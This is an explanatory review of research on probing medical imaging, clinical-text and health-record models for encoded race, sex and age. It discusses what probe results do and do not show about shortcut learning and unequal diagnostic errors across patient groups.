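Glocker and colleagues describe three ways a network can relate an attribute to a diagnosis, using the example of sorting marks by colour and by shape.

The two tasks may depend on entirely different features. In that case, a network trained on colour keeps nothing useful about shape, so a shape probe fails and the tester can safely conclude that the network isn't using shape.

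The tasks may instead share features but combine them with different weights. In that case, a probe can predict shape perfectly even though shape has no influence on the colour prediction.

Finally, the tasks may use the same features and combine them in the same way, so that anything that changes one prediction also changes the other. If the race and disease predictions were related like this, the network would be unsafe.

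A representation of only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, shows how the last two cases differ. Suppose that the last layer computes its disease score as $h_1 + h_2$, which means its weights are $w = (1, 1)$. Suppose also that a woman's two numbers differ from those of a man with identical lungs by an amount $\delta$. Her disease score then differs from his by

$$w \cdot \delta = \delta_1 + \delta_2$$

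If $\delta = (1, -1)$, a probe that computes $h_1 - h_2$ can tell women from men, but a woman and a man with the same lungs get the same disease score. If $\delta = (1, 1)$, the woman's score is 2 points higher. A probe can detect sex in both cases, so the probe's performance doesn't show whether sex changes the disease score.

This is what makes a positive result insufficient evidence of use. It is still necessary. If a model gives one group systematically higher disease scores, then the disease score is itself a weighted sum of the representation that predicts group membership, and a good linear probe will do at least as well. (A model whose reliance on race cancels out on average could escape this test.)

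### Looking for a shared direction

Glocker and colleagues then tried to work out which case applied to their disease network. Their first evidence came from the network trained on all three tasks, which detected disease about as well as the ordinary one. Its AUROC for recognising X-rays with no disease was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary network. Adding race and sex labels to the training had not helped, which suggests that this information isn't useful for the diagnosis.

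Glocker and colleagues found that a probe for race on the ordinary network fell 0.17 short of the three-task network. They use this gap to answer the objection that the ordinary network might already have learned to encode race and sex, so that the extra labels added nothing. If it had, they argue, the probe should have matched the three-task network. The gap shows that the ordinary network encodes race less strongly, but the weaker signal could still be strong enough to use.

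They also examined the representations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which patients' lists of numbers vary most. In the disease network, the main direction separated healthy from sick patients. Men and women had nearly the same distribution along this direction, and among the racial groups only Asian and Black patients differed significantly. In the three-task network, the main direction mostly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. These directions are perpendicular by construction, like $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ in the example above, so this pattern supports the harmless case.

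However, the analysis covered four of 1,024 possible directions, and the last layer can use all of them. The network's outputs are a more direct check, and the scores for pleural effusion did have a different distribution for Black patients than for White or Asian patients.

This difference also appeared in the diagnoses. The researchers resampled the CheXpert test set so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates, and they used one decision threshold for everyone. For "no finding", the label for a healthy X-ray, false positive rates no longer differed between groups. For effusion, the network detected 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients.

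Both predictions come from the same 1,024 numbers, so they share a single race probe score. That score did not indicate that the gap would close for one condition and persist for the other. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race for either prediction, though they warned that their methods could miss weak links. They also said the disease labels might contain errors if doctors had systematically misdiagnosed some groups.

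### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that a developer trains on a very large dataset so that others can reuse its representations for many tasks. Users often keep it frozen and train only a small classifier on top, which needs far less data. They therefore inherit whatever the representations encode.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, inspected a chest X-ray foundation model. Its developers had trained it on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India. The weights are private, but users can submit an X-ray and get back its representation.

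The researchers tested whether the CheXpert representations differed between men and women, and between each pair of racial groups, along their three main directions of variation. They didn't fit a race probe. Of the 12 comparisons, 10 were statistically significant, against 4 for the disease network from their earlier study. They also trained three disease detectors on the frozen representations and scored each by its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. For women, the score on "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below the detector's average across groups. For Black patients, the score on effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% below. The gaps were smaller in the ordinary disease network.

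This is better evidence of a problem than a high probe score, because sex and race differences lay along the same directions as disease and diagnosis was also worse. It doesn't prove that the overlap caused the worse diagnosis, because the two networks differed in training data and method, and the detectors built on the foundation model were worse overall. The researchers suggested that freezing the foundation model explained part of the gap, since the ordinary network had adjusted all its weights to CheXpert. The ordinary network had also started from weights trained on everyday photographs, which helps explain why its race scores were so close to the photograph network's.

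*Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* (Santos, Marzullo and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a developer could remove such information. The team computed embeddings of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images with two foundation models, CXR Foundation (1,376 numbers per image) and BiomedCLIP (512). Small neural networks trained on these embeddings could predict sex, age, ethnicity and type of health insurance, with each patient's images kept in a single data split.

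Next they ranked the numbers in the embedding by how strongly each one affected the prediction, deleted the top 10%, 20% and 50%, and retrained the probe each time. Even with 50% deleted, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and the other predictions hardly changed.

If a probe scored 0.99 and every column of the embedding carried an equal, independent share of the signal, deleting half of the columns would lower the score to about 0.95. The score actually fell by less than 0.01 after the most informative half was deleted, so the columns largely repeat one another's information about sex. Developers therefore can't make embeddings safe to share by leaving out the columns that reveal the most. Concept erasure, which removes directions that run across all the columns, is a stronger method, but this experiment didn't test it.

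The probe may have found little about insurance beyond what a patient's age reveals. Most Americans move to Medicare, the federal insurance programme, at 65, so anyone who can estimate a patient's age can often guess their insurance.

### Tissue slides, retinas and heart signals

In pathology, Chen, Verma and colleagues used 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026). They cut each slide into small tiles, and a frozen foundation model turned each tile into 384 numbers. A small attention network learned which tiles to weight most heavily and predicted the patient's attribute from the weighted combination. This probe is more flexible than a logistic regression because it can ignore thousands of tiles and concentrate on a few.

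They trained separate probes for 25 organs, leaving out organs such as the prostate and uterus when they predicted sex.

| Attribute | Mean AUROC | Lowest organ | Highest organ | Mean drop within diagnosis groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | Pancreas, 0.594 | Stomach, 0.970 | 0.010 |
| Age group | 0.733 | Pancreas, 0.545 | Breast, 0.882 | 0.022 |
| Recorded race | 0.662 | Pancreas, 0.526 | Skin, 0.793 | 0.012 |

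For the last column, the researchers grouped specimens with similar diagnoses and computed the AUROC within each group, much like the conditional AUROC. The drops are small, so differences in diagnosis between the groups explain little of the result. The age scores deserve more caution than the others because the researchers split the data by case for age but by patient for sex and race. The age probe could therefore score higher by identifying patients from its training data.

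The researchers also trained probes on groups of cases with matching diagnoses, which lowered the mean score for race to 0.594. Training on randomly formed groups lowered it to 0.607, so most of the drop came from the training procedure rather than the matching.

One strength of the study is that Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, contains slides from many hospitals whose patients differ. Networks can recognise which hospital sent a slide, so a race probe there could succeed by recognising the hospital.

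Chen and colleagues could only suggest what their probes were detecting. For race in skin, pigment in the outer layer is an obvious candidate, and the group's earlier work had pointed to that layer. But doctors biopsy psoriasis at different rates in different racial groups, so the slides may also reflect who gets a biopsy. No one has established why the score for sex in stomach tissue was 0.970, but possible explanations include sex differences in cancer subtypes and in how the stomach lining responds to *Helicobacter pylori*, a common infection.

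In 2018, researchers showed that neural networks could be trained to predict a patient's age, sex and smoking status from photographs of the retina. Features extracted by foundation models also contain some of this information, even though the models weren't trained to predict it. *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* reports an AUROC of 0.82 for predicting sex from photographs that the researchers had matched to the right patient, and 0.77 from the rest.

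*Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) examined a network trained only to recognise the same eye in different photographs. Logistic regressions on its embeddings scored 0.70 for sex, 0.75 for decade of age and 0.78 for the imaging device. The paper describes the embeddings' ability to predict demographics as limited, but training on identity alone had not removed information about sex, age or the imaging device from them.

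Models can also predict age and sex from heart signals. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a foundation model for electrocardiograms (ECGs) and for pulse waves measured through the skin by an optical sensor. A classifier built from many small decision trees could predict sex from the foundation model's embeddings, and a similar model explained 61% of the variation in age. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026) compared performance across racial groups instead of probing for race. An ECG foundation model that predicted heart failure had the smallest racial gaps in performance when it started from pretrained weights and the largest when it started from random weights.

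### Race signals without racial variety in training

Mammography provides the clearest test of whether a model learns race from the mix of patients in its training data. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction*, Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to grade breast density on the standard four-step scale, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. Their data covered 23,057 women at four Emory University hospital sites in Atlanta.

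A network that recognised race could have used it as a shortcut to improve its density predictions. In the test set, 41% of Black women's examinations, 52% of White women's and 73% of Asian women's fell into the two densest grades.

The researchers trained one network on images of Black women only, one on images of White women only, and one on both. They then froze each network and fitted a new last layer to tell Black from White women. A network trained only on images of Black women couldn't have learned an association between race and density from them. If training on both groups teaches a network to recognise race, the mixed network should therefore have scored highest.

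| Network | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Density, Black women only | 0.81 |
| Density, White women only | 0.83 |
| Density, both groups | 0.79 |
| Trained directly on race | 0.95 |

It had the lowest score. The density grade can't account for these scores either, because the grades in the test set would distinguish Black from White women with an AUROC of only about 0.57. The mammograms contained information about race, and each network's general-purpose features retained some of it.

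The density grades were about equally accurate for all three racial groups. Accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 83.3% across the three networks and three groups, and statistical tests confirmed that the groups were within 2 percentage points of each other. This included Asian women, whose images the researchers had kept out of training. A probe easily recovered race, but the networks did not show the usual sign of harm, a clear gap in accuracy between groups.

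This made Khara and colleagues confident that the networks don't use race. It is good evidence, especially for the networks trained on one group, but equal accuracy doesn't quite prove that the mixed network ignores race. A network could use race in borderline cases, becoming more accurate for some women and less accurate for others, with no change in overall accuracy. To rule that out, a tester has to change the representation and check whether the prediction changes too. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) does this for retinal and chest X-ray models by deleting the directions that separate patients by sex and age.

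## Probing models of clinical notes and health records

Unlike an X-ray, a clinical note may state the patient's race in its first line. A doctor may write "72-year-old Caucasian man" and then call the patient "he" throughout. A note without these words may still mention a pregnancy, a husband or a church, and the writer's choice of words may vary with the patient. So a probe that predicts sex or race from a language model's representation of a note may only be detecting these cues in the text. A hospital can delete the explicit mentions, but the indirect cues are much harder to remove because many of them are part of the medical content.

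### What remains after de-identification

American hospitals often de-identify notes under a rule called Safe Harbor, which requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, addresses and dates. Sex and race are not on the list, so a de-identified note can still call the patient "she".

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital, through standard de-identification software, then trained copies of BERT to predict six attributes from the de-identified notes. BERT predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy.

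Jiang and colleagues compared how well classifiers predicted a patient's borough from different inputs. The AUROC was 0.586 with only the diagnosis, 0.784 with the de-identified note and 0.828 with the original note. They concluded that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. But if the original notes had regularly included the patient's address, the AUROC for those notes should have been close to 1.0. The notes probably seldom included it, so the de-identification software had few addresses to remove.

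The researchers fine-tuned all of BERT's weights to predict each attribute, so these scores, like those of Gichoya and colleagues' race networks, measure how much information about the attribute is in the input, not how much a clinical model would retain.

### Predicting race from redacted nursing notes

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of race in clinical text, used nursing notes on about 28,000 patients in MIMIC-III, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and about 30,000 patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York. All the patients had reported their race as Black or White.

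To find words to delete, the researchers first fitted a logistic regression to predict race from how often each word appeared in a patient's notes, ignoring word order (a "bag of words"). They reviewed the words with the largest weights and deleted those that named a race: African-American, African, Black, Creole, Caucasian and White. From the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that indicated race.

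New classifiers fitted to the redacted notes still distinguished Black from White patients, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The best classifier combined logistic regression and decision trees and used only word counts. In Boston it beat SciBERT, a language model fine-tuned for the same task.

Some of the remaining clues were medical. "Sickle" and "asthma" pointed to Black patients, who have higher rates of sickle cell disease and asthma. In the Boston data, which included newborns in intensive care, "Mongolian" had by far the largest weight, presumably from "Mongolian spot", a bluish birthmark most common in babies with darker skin.

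Other clues are harder to justify. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, though nurses should record these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suspected that nurses might be missing them on darker skin, but couldn't establish this from their data. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) found that "refused" appeared about twice as often in MIMIC-III notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients.

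The redaction also left in "Baptist", "kosher" and "Russian", which don't name a race but can hint at one. There is no sharp line between an explicit mention and an indirect cue, so a study that claims to have removed race from its notes should publish its list of deleted words.

Deleting more words helped only slowly. Without the 25 most predictive words for each race, the Boston AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.73.

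Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 doctors, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. The team argued from this that human reviewers could not tell if a model was relying on race. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the team picked four notes that its model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would also have scored around 50% on them. The best classifiers also read all of a patient's notes together, about 24 per patient in Boston.

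Their last experiment concerned fairness. They took the redacted notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, marked half the patients at random as eligible for an imaginary treatment, and assigned it less often to eligible Black patients than to eligible White patients. Then they trained a logistic regression to predict treatment from the notes and the eligibility marker. When the treatment gap in the training data was 10 percentage points, the model recommended treatment to Black patients about 3 points less often. When the gap was 30 points, the difference was almost 10. A model can therefore learn a racial bias from notes that never mention race. But because the researchers invented the bias, the experiment can't show how often this happens with real treatment decisions.

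Soetan's study uses the term "probing" for a different kind of test. It inserted descriptors such as "White male" or "Black male" into 98 sentences from MIMIC-III and compared the probabilities that ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on clinical notes, gave to a missing word. The words "requested" and "agreed" were less probable after "Black male". This shows that an explicit mention of race changes the model's output, but not whether the model can detect race when the text doesn't mention it.

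Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 ran opposite to the word frequencies in the training notes. Soetan takes this as evidence that the model created most of the bias itself. But if the model's differences were unrelated to those frequencies, about 16 would run opposite by chance, and 21 isn't far above that.

### Models that read measurements and codes

Health records also contain a lot of data that isn't text, such as hourly measurements from intensive care. Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used these measurements in *Data encoding for healthcare data democratization and information leakage prevention*. They trained five kinds of neural network on each of three public datasets and, unlike Adam and colleagues, probed the frozen clinical models.

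| Dataset | Stays | What the network predicted | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 21,156 | Death in hospital, from the first 48 hours | Gender, 25 disorders |
| PhysioNet 2012 | 8,000 | Death in hospital, from the first 48 hours | Gender |
| eICU | 122,588 | Acute respiratory failure, from the first 12 hours | Gender, ethnicity |

The probe was a single linear layer on the penultimate layer's output. It could predict gender from all five kinds of network on all three datasets. The ethnicity result comes only from models predicting respiratory failure, so it doesn't show that models predicting death encode ethnicity.

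These inputs contained no words such as "she", so the probes presumably detected sex from the measurements. Blood values such as haemoglobin and creatinine differ on average between men and women. Thakur and colleagues were more worried about the disorders, which the probes predicted with an average AUROC of about 0.7, roughly as well as networks trained to predict them. The probes could even predict chronic conditions that had little association with death in this dataset.

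To reduce the leakage, the researchers scrambled the measurements before training. They cut each signal into four-hour pieces and applied a secret random transformation to each piece, either multiplying it by a random matrix or running it through a random quantum circuit. With the quantum version, the main predictions got 2% to 5% worse and the gender predictions got 20% to 23% worse. But the probe was linear, so it may have missed some of the remaining gender signal.

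Newer foundation models process a patient's history as a sequence of codes, with one token for each diagnosis, drug or procedure, much as a language model processes words. Some tokens can state a sensitive attribute directly. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a typical record begins with the patient's age band and gender, so a probe that predicted sex from this model's representations might only be detecting the gender token. A tester could check by deleting that token, recomputing the representations and refitting the probe. Any remaining signal would have to come from the rest of the record, such as codes for pregnancy or prostate disease.

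Probes for recorded race or sex in these models are hard to find, and published work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly looked at other questions. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) fitted linear probes to two such models, CEHR-GPT and MOTOR, to predict 26 types of cancer. *FoMoH* (2025) compared how well several models predict disease in men and women. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) is the closest to a privacy audit. It tested whether embeddings leak sensitive medical facts and whether a patient's record was in the training data.

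### Two vectors from one summariser

Liu and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of a clinical language model. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to write the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The model read discharge notes with that section removed, taken from MIMIC-IV, a later collection from the same Boston hospital. The researchers then compared its summaries with the clinicians' versions.

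They audited two vectors from the model's final layer: the representation of the last token before the model starts to write, and the average over all tokens in the prompt. They fitted the probes on 20,000 notes and tested them on 2,500 notes from other patients, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "other" patients.

They also tried to remove race from the last-token vector while the model was learning to write summaries, using a method called gradient reversal. This trains the summariser against a small classifier, the discriminator, which tries to predict recorded race from the vector. Each training step works as follows:

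1. The summariser processes a batch of notes, and the computer calculates a loss, $L_{\text{sum}}$, that is lower when the summariser gives higher probability to the clinician's words.
2. The summariser processes a second batch with equal numbers from each race group. The discriminator predicts race from the vectors, and the computer calculates its cross-entropy, $L_{\text{race}}$.
3. The computer calculates the gradient of $L_{\text{race}}$, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect it. The discriminator's weights change so as to lower $L_{\text{race}}$, which makes it better at predicting race.
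4. Before the gradient reaches the summariser, the computer reverses its sign and multiplies it by a number $\lambda$. The summariser's weights therefore change in a way that makes the discriminator worse, as well as in a way that improves the summaries.

In its simplest form, with $\theta$ for the summariser's weights, $\phi$ for the discriminator's and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{race}}}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{sum}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{race}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

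Liu and colleagues kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained only small added matrices, a low-compute technique called LoRA. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps. On a separate validation set, they kept the copies whose last-token vector gave a linear probe an accuracy within 2.5 points of chance, then chose the one with the best summaries, which was the copy with $\lambda = 0.02$ at step 1,200. Afterwards they fitted new probes to its frozen vectors, since the summariser may have learned to fool only the discriminator it was trained against.

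| What the classifier read | Accuracy on five race groups |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.200 |
| Last-token vector, ordinary training | 0.230 |
| Last-token vector, gradient reversal, step 1,200 | 0.203 |
| Last-token vector, gradient reversal, step 2,000 | 0.227 |
| Average vector, gradient reversal, step 1,200 | about 0.32 |
| Summaries by the model at step 1,200 | 0.299 |
| Summaries by clinicians | 0.298 |

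The vector rows show results for linear probes. A small neural network gave similar results for the last-token vector, with 0.206 for step 1,200 and 0.228 for step 2,000. The researchers fine-tuned ClinicalBERT to classify the summaries.

At step 1,200, the probe's results on the last-token vector were indistinguishable from chance, and the summaries had hardly worsened. Their ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the clinician's summary on a scale of 0 to 100, was 14.5, compared with 14.9 after ordinary training. But the probe had recovered little from this vector to begin with. In the final layer, the vector is used only to produce the first word of the summary. For later words, the model uses what it computed for the earlier tokens, so this vector doesn't need to hold the whole note.

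The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The chosen copy scored 0.203 on the test set but 0.223 on the validation set, which also had 2,500 notes. That difference is almost as big as the improvement itself, from 0.230 to 0.203. The effect is probably real, because it appeared again in Qwen, another language model, where accuracy was 0.231 after ordinary training and 0.200 with gradient reversal.

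### Why the protection faded and didn't spread

By step 2,000 the accuracy was back to 0.227, about the same as after ordinary training. Liu and colleagues suggest that as the summariser kept improving, its representations shifted and race became detectable again. Gradient reversal doesn't prevent this, because it only pushes the summariser away from the pattern the discriminator is currently detecting.

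Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 didn't help. It ruined the summaries, with a ROUGE-L of 7.2, and the probe still scored 0.228 at step 2,000. The researchers therefore recommend testing the saved copies of the model and choosing one, instead of assuming that the last is the safest.

The average vector hardly changed. Linear probes scored about 0.32 on it both before and after gradient reversal. The arithmetic helps to explain this. The average over $n$ tokens is

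$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and training changes only the last token's vector by $\delta$, the average changes by $\delta/1000$. Training actually changes weights that affect every token, so it could have removed information about race from the other vectors too. But the method didn't train for this, because the discriminator received only the last token's vector. The earlier vectors also have to carry the clinical details used in the summary, and many of those details are associated with race.

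The researchers then applied gradient reversal to the average itself, using a more flexible discriminator. The lowest validation accuracy they reached was 0.308. A race signal spread over hundreds of tokens seems much harder to remove than one in a single vector.

They repeated the audit for recorded gender, with equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5. Gradient reversal lowered the accuracy on the last-token vector from 0.769 to 0.700, but accuracy on the average vector was still 0.995. That score isn't surprising, because the dataset includes only notes with a "Sex" section. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), which altered a general language model's activations, likewise found gender concentrated in a few places and race more spread out.

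A hospital has to audit the vector it stores. If it stores the average of the token vectors for a search index, a good result on the last token's vector doesn't show whether that average reveals sensitive attributes.

It also has to consider the text it shares. ClinicalBERT could predict race from the model's summaries and from the clinicians' summaries equally well. Fewer than 1% of the model's summaries named a race or ethnic group, so most of the signal must have been indirect. When the researchers told the original model to stay neutral about demographics, it did not hide race any better, and words such as "race" and "ethnicity" turned up in 46% of its summaries. The only training runs whose summaries gave ClinicalBERT almost nothing were those with a high $\lambda$, and their summaries were useless. If a vendor receives the summaries anyway, cleaning the last-token vector protects very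 little. (Models that reproduce passages from their training notes, the subject of *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), are a separate risk.)

### What a bag-of-words baseline would add

A probe on an average vector is closely related to a bag of words. Before the first layer, every occurrence of a word has the same list of numbers, $e_v$. If word $v$ appears $c_v$ times among the $n$ tokens, a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

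$$w \cdot \bar{h} = \sum_v \frac{c_v}{n}\,(w \cdot e_v)$$

Each word has a fixed score, $w \cdot e_v$, and the probe sums these scores in proportion to the word counts, so it is a word-count classifier. In later layers, context changes each token's vector, so the model can represent "black" differently in "black stool" and "Black patient". A probe on the final layer could therefore outperform word counts, but checking this requires fitting both to the same notes.

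Liu and colleagues fitted a bag-of-words classifier to the clinicians' summaries but not to the notes that the model read. The classifier was right 32.8% of the time, more often than ClinicalBERT (29.8%) and about as often as the probe on the average vector. This makes it plausible that the vector contained little beyond vocabulary, but it isn't a proper comparison because the summaries and the notes are different texts.

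If the missing baseline, using word counts from the notes, also scored about 0.32, there would be no sign that Llama had inferred race from anything subtler than the words. If it scored 0.25, the model would have combined cues in a way that made race easier to detect, and changing the model might help. The baseline would also show which words reveal the most, and a tester could delete them, recompute the vectors and see how much the probe's score drops. The vector's score matters for a privacy audit whatever the baseline scores.

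Even with that baseline, a probe result from one hospital may not carry over to another, because some of the predictive words will be local. "Baptist" was the strongest sign of a Black patient in New York, but it wasn't among the top words in Boston. Liu and colleagues' second dataset came from the same Boston hospital as their first, so it tested a different form of input but not different patients or writing habits.

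These probes also do not show whether the summariser treats patients differently. Liu and colleagues checked the quality of its summaries for each group. ROUGE-L ranged from 14.3 for Black patients to 14.7 for "other" patients, a difference of less than 3%, although the average vector encoded race. This is only mild evidence against unequal treatment, because ROUGE-L measures just overlapping words, and a summary that left out an important diagnosis could score almost as well as one that included it.

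## Comparing many models: does stronger encoding go with unequal errors?

A single model has one probe score and one set of subgroup gaps, so it can't show whether the two are connected. Researchers therefore train and probe many models to check whether those that encode an attribute more strongly also make more unequal errors. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* describes the reasoning behind this work as an implicit chain in which the model encodes race, the encoded race biases the diagnosis, and the biased diagnosis produces a gap. The middle step has the least direct evidence, but some researchers already rely on it. *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, a study of heart ultrasound models, treats the ability to predict sex and race from a representation as an established proxy for shortcut learning.

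### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a pattern that appears with the disease in the training data but may not elsewhere. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, gives chest drains as one example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so most training images that show a drain also show a collapsed lung. A network can score well by detecting drains, but it will then miss untreated patients, whom the hospital most needs to find.

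A network can also use age as a shortcut. Suppose older patients have effusions more often, and the network raises its effusion score whenever a patient looks old. It will wrongly flag more older patients who have no effusion and miss more young patients who have one. Because such a shortcut should make error rates differ with age, researchers compare probe scores with gaps in error rates.

### 3,456 networks from one hospital's X-rays

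Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR. They paired each of four labels (no finding, effusion, collapsed lung and enlarged heart) with each of four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race). For each of the 16 pairs, they used six training methods, 12 combinations of settings and three random seeds.

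They fitted a linear probe for the attribute to each network and recorded the probe's AUROC. They then measured underdiagnosis. For "no finding", this is the false positive rate, the share of ill patients the network labels healthy. For the three diseases, it is the false negative rate, the share of cases the network misses. The gap is the difference in this rate between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. For age, it reached 30 percentage points.

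Networks with higher probe scores had larger gaps:

| Label | Attribute | Correlation between probe AUROC and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but each was computed from far fewer than 3,456 networks. The reported P values imply about 25 to 35. Ordinary training produced 36 networks for each pair, and the researchers dropped any with an AUROC below 0.7, so the table probably describes ordinarily trained networks that differ only in their settings and random seeds.

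All the networks in a row learned from the same patients and labels, so differences in training data can't explain differences between them. But the researchers didn't set the encoding strength directly. It varied along with everything else the training settings affect, so a third factor could be affecting both the probe score and the error gap. Suppose older ill patients tend to have extensive disease and younger ones a single faint abnormality. A network that responds mainly to extensive disease will have a representation that predicts age well, and it will call more ill young patients healthy. Its probe score and error gap will both be high, even if it never uses age as such.

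Yang and colleagues acknowledged that a network may encode an attribute without using it, but they wrote in their section headings that encoding "leads to fairness gaps", which a correlation can't establish.

### Closing the gap at home

Some of the six training methods are designed to prevent shortcuts. Two give more weight to small or badly served groups. Two others use an adversary to remove group information from the representation, much like the gradient reversal that Liu and colleagues applied to a summariser. One of these does so separately for each diagnosis.

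These methods worked on new patients from the Boston hospital. Ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other, and the best alternatives closed that gap with a similar overall AUROC. But they did worse on other measures. Among the "no finding" networks, those with smaller error gaps between age groups had larger calibration gaps (a correlation of −0.85). When a calibrated model gives patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them have the condition. With a calibration gap, that 30% is more accurate for one group than for another.

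The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not always carry over. For effusion and age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 pairs of finding and patient attribute, and weakly positive for three more.

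For example, one network trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost equal false positive rates for women and men on that dataset. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that no test at the first hospital would have revealed.

### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, dealt with the problem of a third factor by controlling the encoding strength themselves. For age, their test works as follows:

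1. Build a network with shared layers and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age.
2. During training, multiply the gradient from the age output by a chosen number before it reaches the shared layers. A negative number weakens the encoding, as in gradient reversal, zero gives ordinary training, and a positive number strengthens the encoding.
3. Repeat this for 25 different numbers with five random seeds each, which gives 125 networks.
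4. Fit a new linear probe for age to each network. The probe's average error in years measures the encoding.
5. Measure how steeply the network's true and false positive rates change with age.
6. Check whether networks that encode age more strongly also have larger gaps, using a rank correlation.

A probe of an ordinary effusion network, trained on a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, estimated age with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the mean age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age gave 6.4. The test varied how strongly networks encoded age, covering most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

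In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with a larger gap.

| Diagnosis | Attribute | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Age | Original | 0.22 |
| Effusion | Age | Altered to widen the age difference between patients with and without effusion | 0.67 |
| Effusion | Age | Altered to remove the age difference | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart | Race (Black or White) | CheXpert | 0.47 |
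| Acne | Age | Skin photographs | 0.18 (not significant) |

The three effusion rows are a good check on the method. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without, and the test found weak shortcut learning. Brown and colleagues then discarded some patients to widen the difference to 11 years, and the correlation tripled. When they instead matched the two groups by age, the correlation disappeared.

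For race, some of the networks had smaller gaps than the ordinary network and were just as accurate. Reducing the encoding of age in the original effusion data also seemed to narrow the gap slightly, but it made the networks less accurate. A gap can shrink because a network has become worse for everyone, so a tester has to check accuracy as well.

The acne result is a reason not to infer shortcut learning from a probe alone. Changing how strongly the network encoded age had no clear effect on the gap in acne detection between age groups, even though the network encoded age strongly, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and detection was much worse in older patients. The gap may exist because acne looks different in older people or because the network saw too few examples. However, the correlation for acne was 0.18, not much smaller than the 0.22 that counted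 as shortcut learning for effusion, and the test shows only whether an effect is statistically detectable, not how large it is.

The most useful comparison is between networks that encoded age about equally strongly. Among networks whose probes were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in those trained on age-matched data and 47% in those trained on the widened data. Networks with similar probe scores can therefore have almost no error gap between ages or a very large one, depending on their training data.

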